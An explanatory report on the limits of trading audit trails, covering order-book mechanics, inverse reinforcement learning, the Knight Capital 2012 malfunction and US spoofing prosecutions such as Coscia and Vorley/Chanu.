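# What order records cannot show about a trading algorithm's intent or the cause of a price move

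## What an order record contains

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a financial instrument, such as a share or a futures contract (an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date). An order record is a time-stamped list of events, showing when a trader placed the order and when anyone later changed it, routed it to another trading venue, cancelled it or filled it. Regulators use large collections of these records, called audit trails, to reconstruct trading. The main one in the United States is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in shares and exchange-listed options. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to figures in the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of those markets.

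Computer programs send most of these orders, so an investigator who wants to know why a price collapsed, or whether a firm manipulated it, can look up what each program did, often to the thousandth of a second. Even with this data, regulators, courts and economists have argued for years about questions such as what the orders were for and whether the price would have fallen without them. Investigators of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task by acting through software tools, with little human direction) face a similar difficulty when all they have is a list of the agent's actions.

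### How an order book works

Buyers and sellers on an electronic exchange send their orders to a computer called the matching engine. It keeps the order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose buyers are bidding for 700 shares of an invented company, Halden, at $20.00 and 1,200 at $19.99, while sellers are offering 400 at $20.02 and 900 at $20.03. The best bid is two cents below the best offer, so nothing trades. Traders call this gap the spread.

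A new buyer can pay 20.02 at once, and the engine fills her order against the sellers already waiting and takes their shares off the book. Or she can bid less, perhaps 20.01, and wait until a seller accepts that price or she cancels. On most exchanges the engine fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first. A waiting order therefore has a place in a queue, and if its owner changes the price, it goes to the back of the queue at the new price.

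Cancelling orders is a normal part of trading. Market makers are firms that keep both a bid and an offer in the book and try to earn the spread between them. If bad news about Halden arrives, a market maker whose bid is still at 20.00 will buy shares that are now worth less from whoever reacted fastest. To avoid this, it cancels the bid and posts a lower one, and its programs may do this many times a second. High-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, often work as market makers. SEC staff put the median daily number of quotes in listed options at about 243.8 billion by March 2025, up from 8.8 billion in January 2017, and very few of those quotes led to a trade. A cancelled order is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing on its own, although spoofing, the offence of bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order fills, also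 produces cancelled orders.

Large investors have a different problem. A pension fund that wants 50,000 Halden shares will find only 1,300 on offer near the current price, and if it shows a bid for the full amount, sellers will ask for more. Its broker therefore gives the job to an execution algorithm, a program that splits the large "parent" order into small "child" orders and releases them over minutes or hours, either on a timetable or in proportion to how much everyone else is trading. (A program of this type was selling stock index futures during the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour.)

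### The life of one order

Suppose the fund asks its broker at 10:15 to buy 50,000 Halden shares for no more than 20.05 each, and the broker's algorithm begins with a child order for 500 shares at 20.01. A simplified audit trail would contain the following lines, all for buy orders in Halden shares (HLD).

| Time | Firm | Account | Instrument, side | Price | Size | Event | Order number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
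| 10:15:00.000 | Broker | C-7731 | HLD, buy | 20.05 limit | 50,000 | Receipt from customer | B1 |
| 10:15:02.310 | Broker | C-7731 | HLD, buy | 20.01 | 500 | Child order, from B1 | B1-1 |
| 10:15:02.311 | Broker | | HLD, buy | 20.01 | 500 | Route to exchange | B1-1 |
| 10:15:02.312 | Exchange | | HLD, buy | 20.01 | 500 | Receipt of B1-1 from broker | X9 |
| 10:15:04.120 | Exchange | | HLD, buy | 20.01 | 200 | Fill, against sell order X12 | X9 |
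| 10:15:06.480 | Exchange | | HLD, buy | 20.00 | 300 | Price change | X9 |
| 10:15:09.955 | Exchange | | HLD, buy | 20.00 | 300 | Cancellation | X9 |

Real lines have more fields, such as the order type and how long the order remains valid. The broker would file its own lines for the last two events.

The exchange's lines have no account number, because the exchange dealt only with the broker. An investigator can trace the cancellation back to the pension fund through the order numbers. X9 arrived as B1-1, which came from B1, which belongs to account C-7731. The CAT works in much the same way, using what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the central database links the identifiers and assigns one number to the whole life of the order. That number must also cover orders a broker creates by splitting a customer's order or merging several. Merging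 makes the links harder to draw. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Tech Specs Order Events v1.0* (2018), a reporting manual for brokers, has an appendix on the links for "representative" orders, which a broker sends to market on behalf of orders it already holds.

Linked lines also let the investigator rebuild the order book. She starts from the book at a known moment and applies every event in sequence. A new order adds shares at its price, a fill or a cancellation removes them, and a price change moves them to the back of another queue. If no other buyer does anything during these seconds, the buying side of Halden's book goes through five states:

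| Moment | Shares bid for at 20.01 | At 20.00 | At 19.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order arrives | 0 | 700 | 1,200 |
| After its arrival | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| After the fill | 300 | 700 | 1,200 |
| After the price change | 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After the cancellation | 0 | 700 | 1,200 |

The order was the best bid in the market for a little over four seconds, and on arrival it made up about a fifth of all visible buying. After the price change it stood behind 700 other shares, so it was unlikely to fill quickly. It stayed there for about three and a half seconds before leaving the book. The book then looked the same as it had at the start, although 200 shares had traded in between.

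### What US regulators collect

The SEC set the scope of the CAT in Rule 613. The adopting release, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), called for customer and order information across all markets, from an order's inception to its execution or cancellation. Today the CAT covers listed shares, listed options and shares that trade over the counter. Exchanges and brokers report the origin or first receipt of each order, every routing and every receipt of a routed order, and all changes, cancellations and executions. The CAT holds a code for each customer but no names. Regulators can use the code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, accounts and exchanges, and they can ask the broker who the customer is.

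Other sources leave out details that regulators need. Electronic blue sheets, an older system that the SEC still uses, cover only executed trades. For the Halden order, they would show a single entry, a purchase of 200 shares at 20.01, and omit the 300 shares that the broker's program canceled. Regulators who suspect spoofing, or layering (a variant that stacks up orders at several prices), use the CAT because they need the cancellations. Market data feeds include quotes and trades, but even when the SEC combines them in one analytical tool, it cannot track an order from its origin through routing to its end.

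The CAT does not cover futures. The most important futures contract for the cases that follow is the E-mini, which is based on the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically at CME, the Chicago exchange group. CME has its own audit trail, and its rules require firms that connect directly to its trading platform to keep every order message they send and every reply they receive. The fields are similar to those in the Halden table: contract, side, price, quantity, account, order number and time stamps. Each message also includes an identifier for the person or team responsible for the order and a mark showing whether the order was entered manually or automatically. CME treats an order as automated if a computer generated it or if an execution algorithm managed its submission.

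The mark shows whether a trader typed in an order or a program sent it, but orders from a market maker's quoting engine, a pension fund's execution algorithm and a program built for spoofing would all carry the same value. Some rulebooks, including the European Union's, also require a code that identifies the particular algorithm, but the code does not describe how the algorithm works.

These records are very good evidence of the sequence, timing and size of orders and of who placed them. They can show that an account had a large sell order in the book while it was bidding, that it cancelled 98% of its bids within a second, or that a firm that blamed others for a price fall had started selling first. Without them, an investigator would have to rely on what traders remembered or chose to admit.

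Order records show the exact sequence of events within a single exchange, because the matching engine handles the orders in a given instrument one at a time. Between firms, the accuracy of the sequence depends on how well their clocks agree. An SEC proposal of November 2026 would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard, and clocks used only for manual order events and allocation reports within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond rule could still differ by 100 milliseconds, which is ample time for a high-frequency program to see a price, respond to it and cancel.

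The same proposal, issued by the SEC on 20 November 2026, would change who runs the CAT. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body now operate it jointly under Rule 613. The SEC wants to rescind that rule, take over the system and have exchanges and brokers report directly to it, or to a body it designates, under a new Rule 17a-26. They would still report "substantially the same information", according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), and Legis1 gives the same account of the data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule. If the SEC adopts the plan in this form, investigators will have the same kinds of events and fields as they do now, and the same gaps in what those can explain.

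### What a perfect record would leave open

Real audit trails contain mistakes. The CAT NMS Plan manual has a section on corrections, with a set format for the files brokers use to repair reports that the system has rejected. Records can also leave out relevant markets, as the CAT leaves out futures. Better data would surely help establish intent or cause in some investigations. This report assumes from here on that the record is complete and accurate, so that missing data cannot explain why a question remains open. The assumed record includes every order in every relevant market, names the account behind each one, and has perfectly synchronised clocks.

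Regulators have hoped for explanations as well as facts. *Technological Challenges to Effective Market Surveillance* (2013), from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, says surveillance should give authorities what they need to understand the underlying causes of a serious disruption. It adds that this may involve talking directly to the firms whose trading raised concern, which implies that the data may not be enough. The same report quotes the SEC's hope that the CAT would provide an account of "what happened, and possibly why".

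For the Halden order, the record settles what happened down to the millisecond. The "why" breaks up into four separate questions:

- What did the program know when it withdrew the last 300 shares, meaning which prices had reached it, how much of the parent order remained to be bought, and what settings had the broker chosen?
- What rule turned that information into a cancellation?
- What was the order for: did someone want the shares, or did someone want other traders to see a bid?
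- What did the order cause, when the record contains only the prices that followed it and none of the prices that would have followed had it never arrived?

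## Why the same orders can come from different programs

At 10:15:09.955 the broker's program cancelled its bid for the last 300 Halden shares. The child order may have reached the time limit in the program's schedule, a competitor's share price may have just dropped, or the pension fund may have called to change its instructions. The exchange would have received the same message in each case.

Explanations like these are easier to compare if we separate a program's state from its decision logic. Algorithm state is everything a program holds at a given moment that affects its next action: its inputs, memory, positions and settings. Decision logic is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from data, that turns this state into an action, which may be to do nothing. In symbols, a = π(s), where s is the state, π is the decision logic and a is the action. If the program uses random numbers,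 the number it has just drawn is part of the state.

Part of the state is public. Other traders can see the order book and the latest trades, and an investigator can rebuild both from the audit trail. Call the public part x and the hidden part h, so that a = π(x, h). The record gives the investigator x and a, and she has to work back to π and h. The hidden part usually includes:

- Signals, such as a forecast that the program computed from news or from prices in another market.
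- Positions elsewhere. A complete order record lets the investigator add up an account's purchases and sales, but it omits a privately negotiated swap, a warehouse full of copper or a client's promise to trade that afternoon.
- Risk limits. A program that has reached its maximum position and a program whose forecast has changed will both stop buying.
- Settings that a person chose that morning, such as how long to wait before paying the higher price.
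- Market data as the program received them. The exchange's clock shows when the book changed, but a data message can reach the program late or never.
- Orders that the program considered but did not send, including any that an internal filter blocked.

Bad input data can make a program trade strangely even when its decision logic is sound. In October 2011, a market-making desk at the US broker Knight Capital mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate quotes when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Someone who saw only the orders would probably have suspected the decision logic, although the fault lay in the data.

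Two programs are observationally equivalent if both would have produced the same record. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market that includes "chartists", which predict the next price move from the last one, and "fundamentalists", which predict it from the gap between the price and a hidden estimate of what the share is worth. Their rules are otherwise identical. If the price has risen from 99 to 100, the hidden estimate is 101, both give their signal full weight and random noise is ignored, then both predict 101, cancel any sell orders that conflict with this prediction and buy. If the price had instead risen from 101 to 102, the chartist would predict 103 and the fundamentalist 101, and they would trade in opposite directions. Two programs can therefore be equivalent for one order or one morning and then diverge, or remain equivalent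 for as long as they are observed.

### Three programs that fit one record

Suppose the best bid for some contract is 100.00 and the best offer is 100.02, and a single account produces these four events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:40:00.000 | Bid for 10 units at 100.00 |
| 10:40:01.000 | Offer of 500 units at 100.03 |
| 10:40:03.000 | Fill: the account buys 10 units at 100.00 |
| 10:40:03.050 | Cancellation of the offer of 500 |

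The account might belong to a dealer that is hedging. The dealer has provisionally agreed to buy 500 units privately from a client, so its program offers 500 for sale on the exchange to offset them. Another client wants 10 units, so the program also bids for 10. Just after that bid fills, the first client backs out, and the program cancels the offer because the dealer has nothing left to offset.

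The same orders might come from a market maker that holds more than it wants, and so offers to sell a lot and bids for only a little. Its program would cancel all remaining orders after any fill, then calculate new prices. Knight introduced a similar rule after the test-data loss, when it changed a control so that the system would stop quoting once it had received an execution.

Or it might belong to a spoofer who wants 10 units cheaply. The offer of 500 is there to make other traders think that the price is about to fall, so that one of them sells to him at 100.00. Once he has his 10 units the large offer is only a risk, because someone might accept it. (What a prosecutor must prove about his purpose is a matter for the next section.)

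All three explanations fit all four lines of the order record, to the millisecond. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know what the program would have done in situations that did not arise during these three seconds.

| Moment | Hedger | Market maker | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers push the price towards 100.03 before the bid for 10 fills | Leaves the offer and sells | Leaves the offer, then cancels everything after the first sale | Cancels the offer or moves it away |
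| The bid for 10 fills and the private deal is still on | Leaves the offer | Cancels it | Cancels it |
| The private deal collapses before the bid for 10 fills | Cancels the offer, keeps the bid | No such deal | No such deal |
| The seconds after the cancellation | Does nothing | Posts new quotes on both sides | Does nothing, or reverses the pattern to resell the 10 |

The most useful moment to examine is when buyers approach the large offer while the small bid is still waiting. Someone who wants to sell 500 units should leave the offer in place for them to buy, while a spoofer should withdraw it before they can.

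An investigator with months of data can check whether the same account repeats the pattern, which can help rule out the hedger but not distinguish the market maker from the spoofer. If the pattern occurs five times, the hedger's client must have backed out just after the small fill each time. If the chance of that is one in a hundred each time, the chance of all five is one in ten billion. (It would be far higher if something linked the two events, for example if the client's offer to the dealer lapsed whenever the market traded at 100.00.) But the market maker and the spoofer would both cancel after every fill, so the odds between them are the same after 5,000 repetitions as after one.

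Suppose that a spoofer cancels nine times in ten when buyers come close to the large order, and a market maker only one time in twenty. One such cancellation multiplies the odds of spoofing by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Observing more episodes therefore makes the two much easier to tell apart if buyers come close in some of them. If buyers come close in one episode out of 200, there is a 78% chance that they never do so in 50 episodes. A spoofer can make this rarer by placing the large order further from the market price, although the order will then probably frighten fewer traders.

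The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption about market makers, and a defendant would dispute it. A burst of buying may mean that the buyers have learned something, so a cautious market maker has good reason to cancel its offer before they reach it. If its program also cancels whenever fewer than 50 units are ahead of its offer in the queue, it will match the spoofer's even at the moment most useful for telling them apart. Further rules could make the two programs identical, so that the only difference would be why someone ran them.

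The table also assumes that the investigator can tell which small order belongs with which large one, but detection software often lacks this information. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method for flagging suspicious orders. Its designers could not observe the genuine order behind them, since a market maker may have posted its sell orders long before it spontaneously decided to push the price up. The designers therefore assumed a genuine order worth $100. They also point out that honest market makers often post orders at several prices on one side of the book to protect themselves against a sudden large move.

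### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding a reward that would explain a given behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of rewards would usually explain the same behaviour.

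The reasoning is short. Time moves in steps, and at each step the program is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state with a known probability. Let the matrix P<sub>π</sub> hold these probabilities for the actions that the program actually chooses, and P<sub>a</sub> the probabilities if it always took action a instead. Let r list the reward in each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount later rewards. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = r + γP<sub>π</sub>V, which gives V = (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>r. The observed behaviour is optimal if no other action would lead to better states on average:

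(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>r ≥ 0 for every action a.

A reward r that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because an agent that values nothing has no reason to act differently. Any constant reward also fits. If a reward fits, so does twice that reward, and if two different rewards fit, so does their sum. Ng and Russell proposed ways of choosing among them, such as taking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible convention, but it comes from the analyst rather than the data.

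Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Other cases matter more to someone who wants to know what an order was for. Suppose one reward function rewards a program only for buying at low prices. A second adds a bonus when the program enters any state in which it has a large offer on display, then takes the bonus back, adjusted for discounting, by the time it leaves. The change adds or subtracts the same total for every course of action from a given starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same. Yet only the second function rewards displaying large offers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem for agents that usually, but not always, choose the better action: their behaviour determines the reward function only up to adjustments of this type. More data from the same setting cannot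 distinguish the two functions, because both predict exactly the same data.

Data from a different setting can sometimes reveal a program's goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for agents of this type, an analyst can identify the reward by observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Waiting for buyers to approach the large offer is an informal version of this method. The method requires the goal to stay the same while the circumstances change, but a trading firm may adjust its program every week. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, still describes the basic problem as ill-posed.

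Inferring a trading program's reward from its orders also requires assuming that the program pursues that reward competently, or at least errs in a known way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an assumption a behavioural model and argue that no realistic model will be entirely right, except possibly in very narrow domains. Trading programs have bugs, stale data and hard limits. A program that stops buying at its risk limit appears to have stopped pursuing profit if the analyst does not know about the limit.

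Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an analyst who does not know how rational the agent is. They split behaviour into a reward R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Any reward then fits any policy, because the planner could be one that outputs π whatever the reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that ignores its reward is hardly more complex than the policy, which makes it one of the simplest explanations. A sensible account of an agent's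 aims and weaknesses contains more detail, so it is less simple by this measure. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives also adds very little length. The same behaviour can therefore be explained about as simply by an agent that wants something and is good at getting it as by one that wants the reverse and is very bad at getting it.

The same orders could come from a competent spoofer or from an honest seller whose faulty program withdraws his offer whenever his other order fills. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the policy perfectly, which is more than any order record provides, but has no outside knowledge of the agent. The part about simplicity is only semi-formal and depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language. Real investigators can use outside knowledge to judge whether a fault is a plausible explanation,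 since they know that firms want to make money and that engineers usually fix faults that lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people reach sensible conclusions in this way, but claim that the assumptions come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. In the three-program example, even assuming that everyone wants to make money does little to distinguish the hedger, the market maker and the spoofer, because all three do.

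### Recognising traders from their orders

Researchers have nevertheless learned a good deal about traders from order data. In the most relevant study, *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (2015), Yang, Qiao and colleagues rebuilt the order book from a month of audit trail data for the E-mini futures contract. They described each moment by five variables: the imbalance between bids and offers at four depths in the book, and the trader's own inventory. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 states. They sorted traders' possible actions into 22 types, such as placing or cancelling an order at the best bid.

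Next they used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each sample of trading, mainly to tell traders apart. For that purpose it hardly matters whether the reward is the trader's real goal, as long as it is similar across one trader's samples and different for other traders. They took 80 samples from each of ten high-volume accounts. For every pair of accounts, they trained a classifier on 60 samples from each and tested it on the remaining 20. On average it identified the right account 96.5% of the time. A simpler version of the method, which assumed that a trader always does the same thing in the same state, was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

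This is a strong result, though it probably overstates the classifier's accuracy a little. The samples appear to be two-hour windows, some of which overlapped by an hour, and the researchers chose the training samples at random, so some of the test data may also have been in the training data. Still, the classifier scored 80% on the hardest pair of accounts, and it seems safe to conclude that large trading programs have recognisable patterns.

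Recognising an account is easier than working out what sort of trader owns it. Yang and colleagues had no true labels for the second task. They started from earlier rules that sorted accounts by volume and inventory, so that a high-frequency trader, for example, was an account that traded a lot and held little. Applied strictly, the rules put almost all of the busiest accounts in the wrong class, so the researchers loosened them. Even then, only 36% of the 120 or so busiest accounts stayed in one class throughout the four weeks. Grouping the ten accounts by their inferred rewards worked better, in that the groups agreed with the researchers' own reading of charts of each account's volume and end-of-day position. This agreement is some evidence for the grouping, but both are interpretations of the same records.

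Wilinski and colleagues built their simulated market to get around this. They wrote the traders' rules themselves, so they knew each account's true class. They made fifteen classes by varying the speed and other settings of market makers, chartists, fundamentalists, traders splitting up large orders and traders acting at random. A classifier trained on labelled examples did well. Methods that group similar accounts without labels always did clearly worse, and could give wrong or even misleading answers. Labelled examples hardly exist for real markets, so the classifier's score is an upper limit on what anyone can expect in practice. The simulation also included no manipulators, and a classifier cannot identify a class missing from its training examples.

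The problem of moments that never occur also arises here. Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) had tried a similar approach on simulated traders in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, and a simulation can run until every state has come up. With real data, Yang and colleagues thought it unlikely that their month would cover every state, so their later method assumes that a trader values similar states similarly. That may be a fair guess about ordinary trading, but it is riskier when applied to what a program does as buyers get close to filling an order that its owner does not want filled.

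Suppose the label is right and the account in the 10:40 example does belong to a market maker. The investigator then knows that quoting on both sides and cancelling often are normal for this account, and that she should look for departures from its own habits. But she still does not know how many units it held at 10:40 or whether its data feed was late, and she has only a rough idea of the rule that led to the cancellation. She also cannot rule out spoofing, because a firm whose usual business is making markets can still place a single deceptive order.

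### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program for 45 minutes. The Register (2012) reported that Knight was buying at the offer price and immediately selling at the bid. In the shares of Exelon, an electric utility, it did this up to 40 times a second and lost 15 cents a share on each round trip. An analyst who saw only these trades and assumed that the program was working as designed would have to conclude that it was designed to lose money.

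Nobody believed that, so people looked for a fault. Nanex, a market data firm, thought that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its market-making program. International Business Times explained that such software would not need to track its net position, because it was not meant to trade with real money. Themis Trading, a brokerage, guessed that someone had reversed the logic of a market-making program, so that it entered offers when it should have entered bids. Themis added that "only the market maker itself will know." Both theories were wrong, although they fitted what outsiders could see.

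These analysts had only public market data. A complete order record, with account names and links from customers' orders to the orders sent to exchanges, would have been much more useful. It would have shown 212 small customer orders going into Knight's order router, the program that sent its child orders to market, and millions of child orders coming out. It would also have shown 4 million executions in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The investigator could have added up Knight's final positions, about $3.5 billion of shares bought in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion sold short in 74. She would have seen that the router kept sending child orders long after it had filled the customers' orders, which fits neither a stray tester nor a market maker with its signs reversed.

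She would still not have known why. Fill confirmations might have failed to arrive, or someone might have mistyped a setting or sabotaged the router. In its order, the SEC drew its explanation from the history of Knight's code and from how the firm's staff had installed it.

The router's code included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold for a customer, so that it would stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on incoming orders that had formerly switched Power Peg on.

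Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and sent child orders without stopping. All eight servers received the same kind of customer order for the same firm. None of the fields in the order records described earlier would identify the server or the version of its code.

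Another part of Knight's system had detected that morning that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, contrary to what an outsider would have assumed. Sell orders in US shares must also carry a mark showing whether the seller is selling "long", which broadly means selling shares it owns, or "short". Knight's short sales were marked "long", so an investigator who relied on the mark to determine what Knight owned would have been misled.

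Knight's own staff also could not work out in time what was producing the orders. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account for trades that the system could not match to customers' orders. They could not quickly tell where the position was coming from because the account collected positions from several sources. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

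While the orders were still going out, the technology team suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and now the flag switched it on there as well. An order record would show this attempt to stop the trading only as more of the same orders.

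## Proving what a trader meant

In the 10:40 example, an account offered 500 units for sale and withdrew them about two seconds later. Whether that was a crime depends on what the account's owner had in mind when the offer went in. US law has banned spoofing in futures markets by name since 2011, when part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation that Congress passed in 2010, took effect. A prosecutor does not have to show that the price moved or that anyone lost money. She has to show the intent to cancel before execution and, for a criminal conviction, that the trader acted knowingly. (No statute bans spoofing in shares by name, so the SEC relies on general bans on fraud and manipulation.)

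The trader must have this intent when he places the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of the programmer Jitesh Thakkar. Suppose the trader who placed the 500-unit offer at 10:40:00 decided at 10:40:02 to withdraw it because a client had just phoned. That is legal. If he had already decided to withdraw the offer when he placed it, he was spoofing. The order record is identical in both cases because it shows when he placed and cancelled the offer, but not when he decided to cancel it.

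The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published guidance on the ban on spoofing in 2013. Under that guidance, recklessness is not enough for a violation, and a trader who cancels the rest of a partly filled order is not spoofing if the order was part of a good-faith attempt to trade. A trader can break the law with a single order, so the CFTC does not need to find a pattern, though in practice investigators nearly always look for one.

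### From cancelled orders to intent

The usual argument from order data runs as follows:

1. The trader placed large orders and cancelled nearly all of them.
2. He had small orders on the other side of the book, and many of those filled.
3. He did this again and again.
4. No lawful strategy would produce these orders.
5. Therefore he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

A complete order record can establish which orders were cancelled, which were filled and how often the pattern was repeated, but not that no lawful strategy explains this pattern. The argument that the trader had unlawful intent depends mostly on that last claim.

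A trader's cancellations prove little about intent unless we know how many of the same orders an honest trader would have cancelled. Suppose a trader placed 500 large orders and only one filled. If honest orders of that size, at that distance from the market price, fill 5% of the time and independently of one another, the chance of so few fills is about one in five billion. If they fill 0.2% of the time, one fill in 500 is the expected number. The trader's record is the same in both cases, so the inference depends on which traders are used for comparison, and the two sides will disagree about that.

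The contrast between large and small orders has a similar weakness, because a small order at the best price usually fills sooner than a large one behind it, whoever owns them. The market maker in the 10:40 example produced the same contrast while trading honestly. The contrast is useful evidence of intent only when it is much sharper than in other traders' orders of similar sizes at similar prices.

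Repetition rules out coincidence, but it does not distinguish between two programs that would both behave this way every time, like the market maker and the spoofer in the last section. Selection is also a problem, because an analyst who searches the data for cases where a small order filled and a large one on the other side was then cancelled will find the pattern in every case she collects. She also needs to count the large orders that the trader placed with no order of his own on the other side, and those he left in place after his small order filled.

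The remaining claim is that no lawful strategy fits the order records. This is difficult to apply to computer programs, because someone wrote the rule for each cancellation before the program placed the order, so every cancellation is planned in some sense. A ban on intending to cancel, read literally, might apply to every market maker whose program withdraws its quotes when the price moves.

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit addressed this objection in 2017, when the futures trader Michael Coscia appealed his conviction. Coscia pointed to fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless it can fill them at once, and to stop-loss orders, which take effect only if the price reaches a chosen level. The court answered that traders place such orders intending to trade if the right conditions arise. It said that traders cancel lawful orders only because of some later event,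 whereas a spoofer never intends his order to fill.

The distinction between planning to cancel an order and planning to cancel it under certain conditions is sensible but hard to apply, because a spoofing program also cancels on conditions. One way to apply it is to look at when the order could still fill. A market maker that plans to cancel when bad news arrives is still willing to trade with anyone who comes before the news. But if the conditions cover nearly every situation in which the order could fill, planning to cancel under those conditions amounts to planning to cancel. There is no obvious line between these extremes. Two traders may each know that their order has a 2% chance of filling, but one would be pleased if it did, while the other sees a fill as a risk he must take to deceive people. Only the second intends to cancel, even though their orders fill equally often.

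### Four criminal cases

In 2015, Coscia became the first person convicted under the spoofing statute. In the autumn of 2011 he traded with two programs that worked the same way. Each program placed a small order to buy a little below the market price, then placed large sell orders to push the price down to it. Once the small order filled, the program cancelled the large ones and ran the routine in reverse to resell at a higher price.

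Coscia's order data were unusually lopsided. On CME's markets, 35.61% of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The prosecution could also show that he differed greatly from other high-frequency traders. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of theirs.

Coscia's defence was that the large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have traded against them. The jury also heard from Jeremiah Park, the programmer who built the software, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and help to pump the market. Park said the program cancelled its large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when part of a large order filled, or when the small order filled completely. Someone who wants to sell 500 contracts and finds a buyer for ten would normally want to keep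 the other 490 on offer. The market maker in the 10:40 example also cancelled after any fill, but it then posted new quotes on both sides. A good analyst might have inferred Park's three conditions from order data, but the data could not have included the conversation in which Coscia said what he wanted the program for.

James Vorley and Cedric Chanu traded precious metals futures at Deutsche Bank and placed their orders by hand. The government charged them with wire fraud, an older and broader offence, for trading between 2008 and 2013. Much of that trading came before the spoofing ban took effect, and prosecutors have five years to bring a spoofing charge but ten to bring a charge of wire fraud that affects a bank. Fraud requires a scheme to deceive, and the defendants argued that placing orders anyone could accept involved no false statement. The trial judge held that an order can carry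 an implied statement and left the jury to decide whether these orders did. In September 2020 the jury convicted Vorley on three counts and Chanu on seven, and acquitted both of conspiracy.

The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Chanu and Vorley* (Flaum, 2022). Judge Flaum wrote that "the defendants' actual actions are not in dispute", so order data could prove nothing further. The data showed that close to 90% of the quantity the pair submitted in "iceberg" orders, which show the market only a small part of their size at a time, was filled, compared with 0.2% for their fully visible orders.

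The choice of order type is evidence of intent. Someone who wants to buy a large amount has a reason to hide the order, like the pension fund that wanted Halden shares. These traders hid the orders that filled and displayed the orders they cancelled. This evidence is not conclusive, since a trader may display a large order to attract someone else who wants to trade a large amount. But I would expect such a trader to get more than 0.2% of the order filled.

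Other evidence showed why they had placed the visible orders. David Liew, a colleague who testified under a plea agreement, described how the method worked and whom it was meant to fool. He accepted that traders often cancel orders for good reasons. But the desk had a rule that only one person, the "book runner", should be active in a market at a time. Liew said that when colleagues knew he was selling and quickly placed and cancelled buy orders, he had good reason to think they were helping him sell. An order record of two accounts on opposite sides of the market would not show that one trader knew what the other was doing. In one of the electronic chats in evidence, Vorley complained about spoofing at the Swiss bank UBS and called it illegal, which made it hard to argue that he saw nothing wrong with it.

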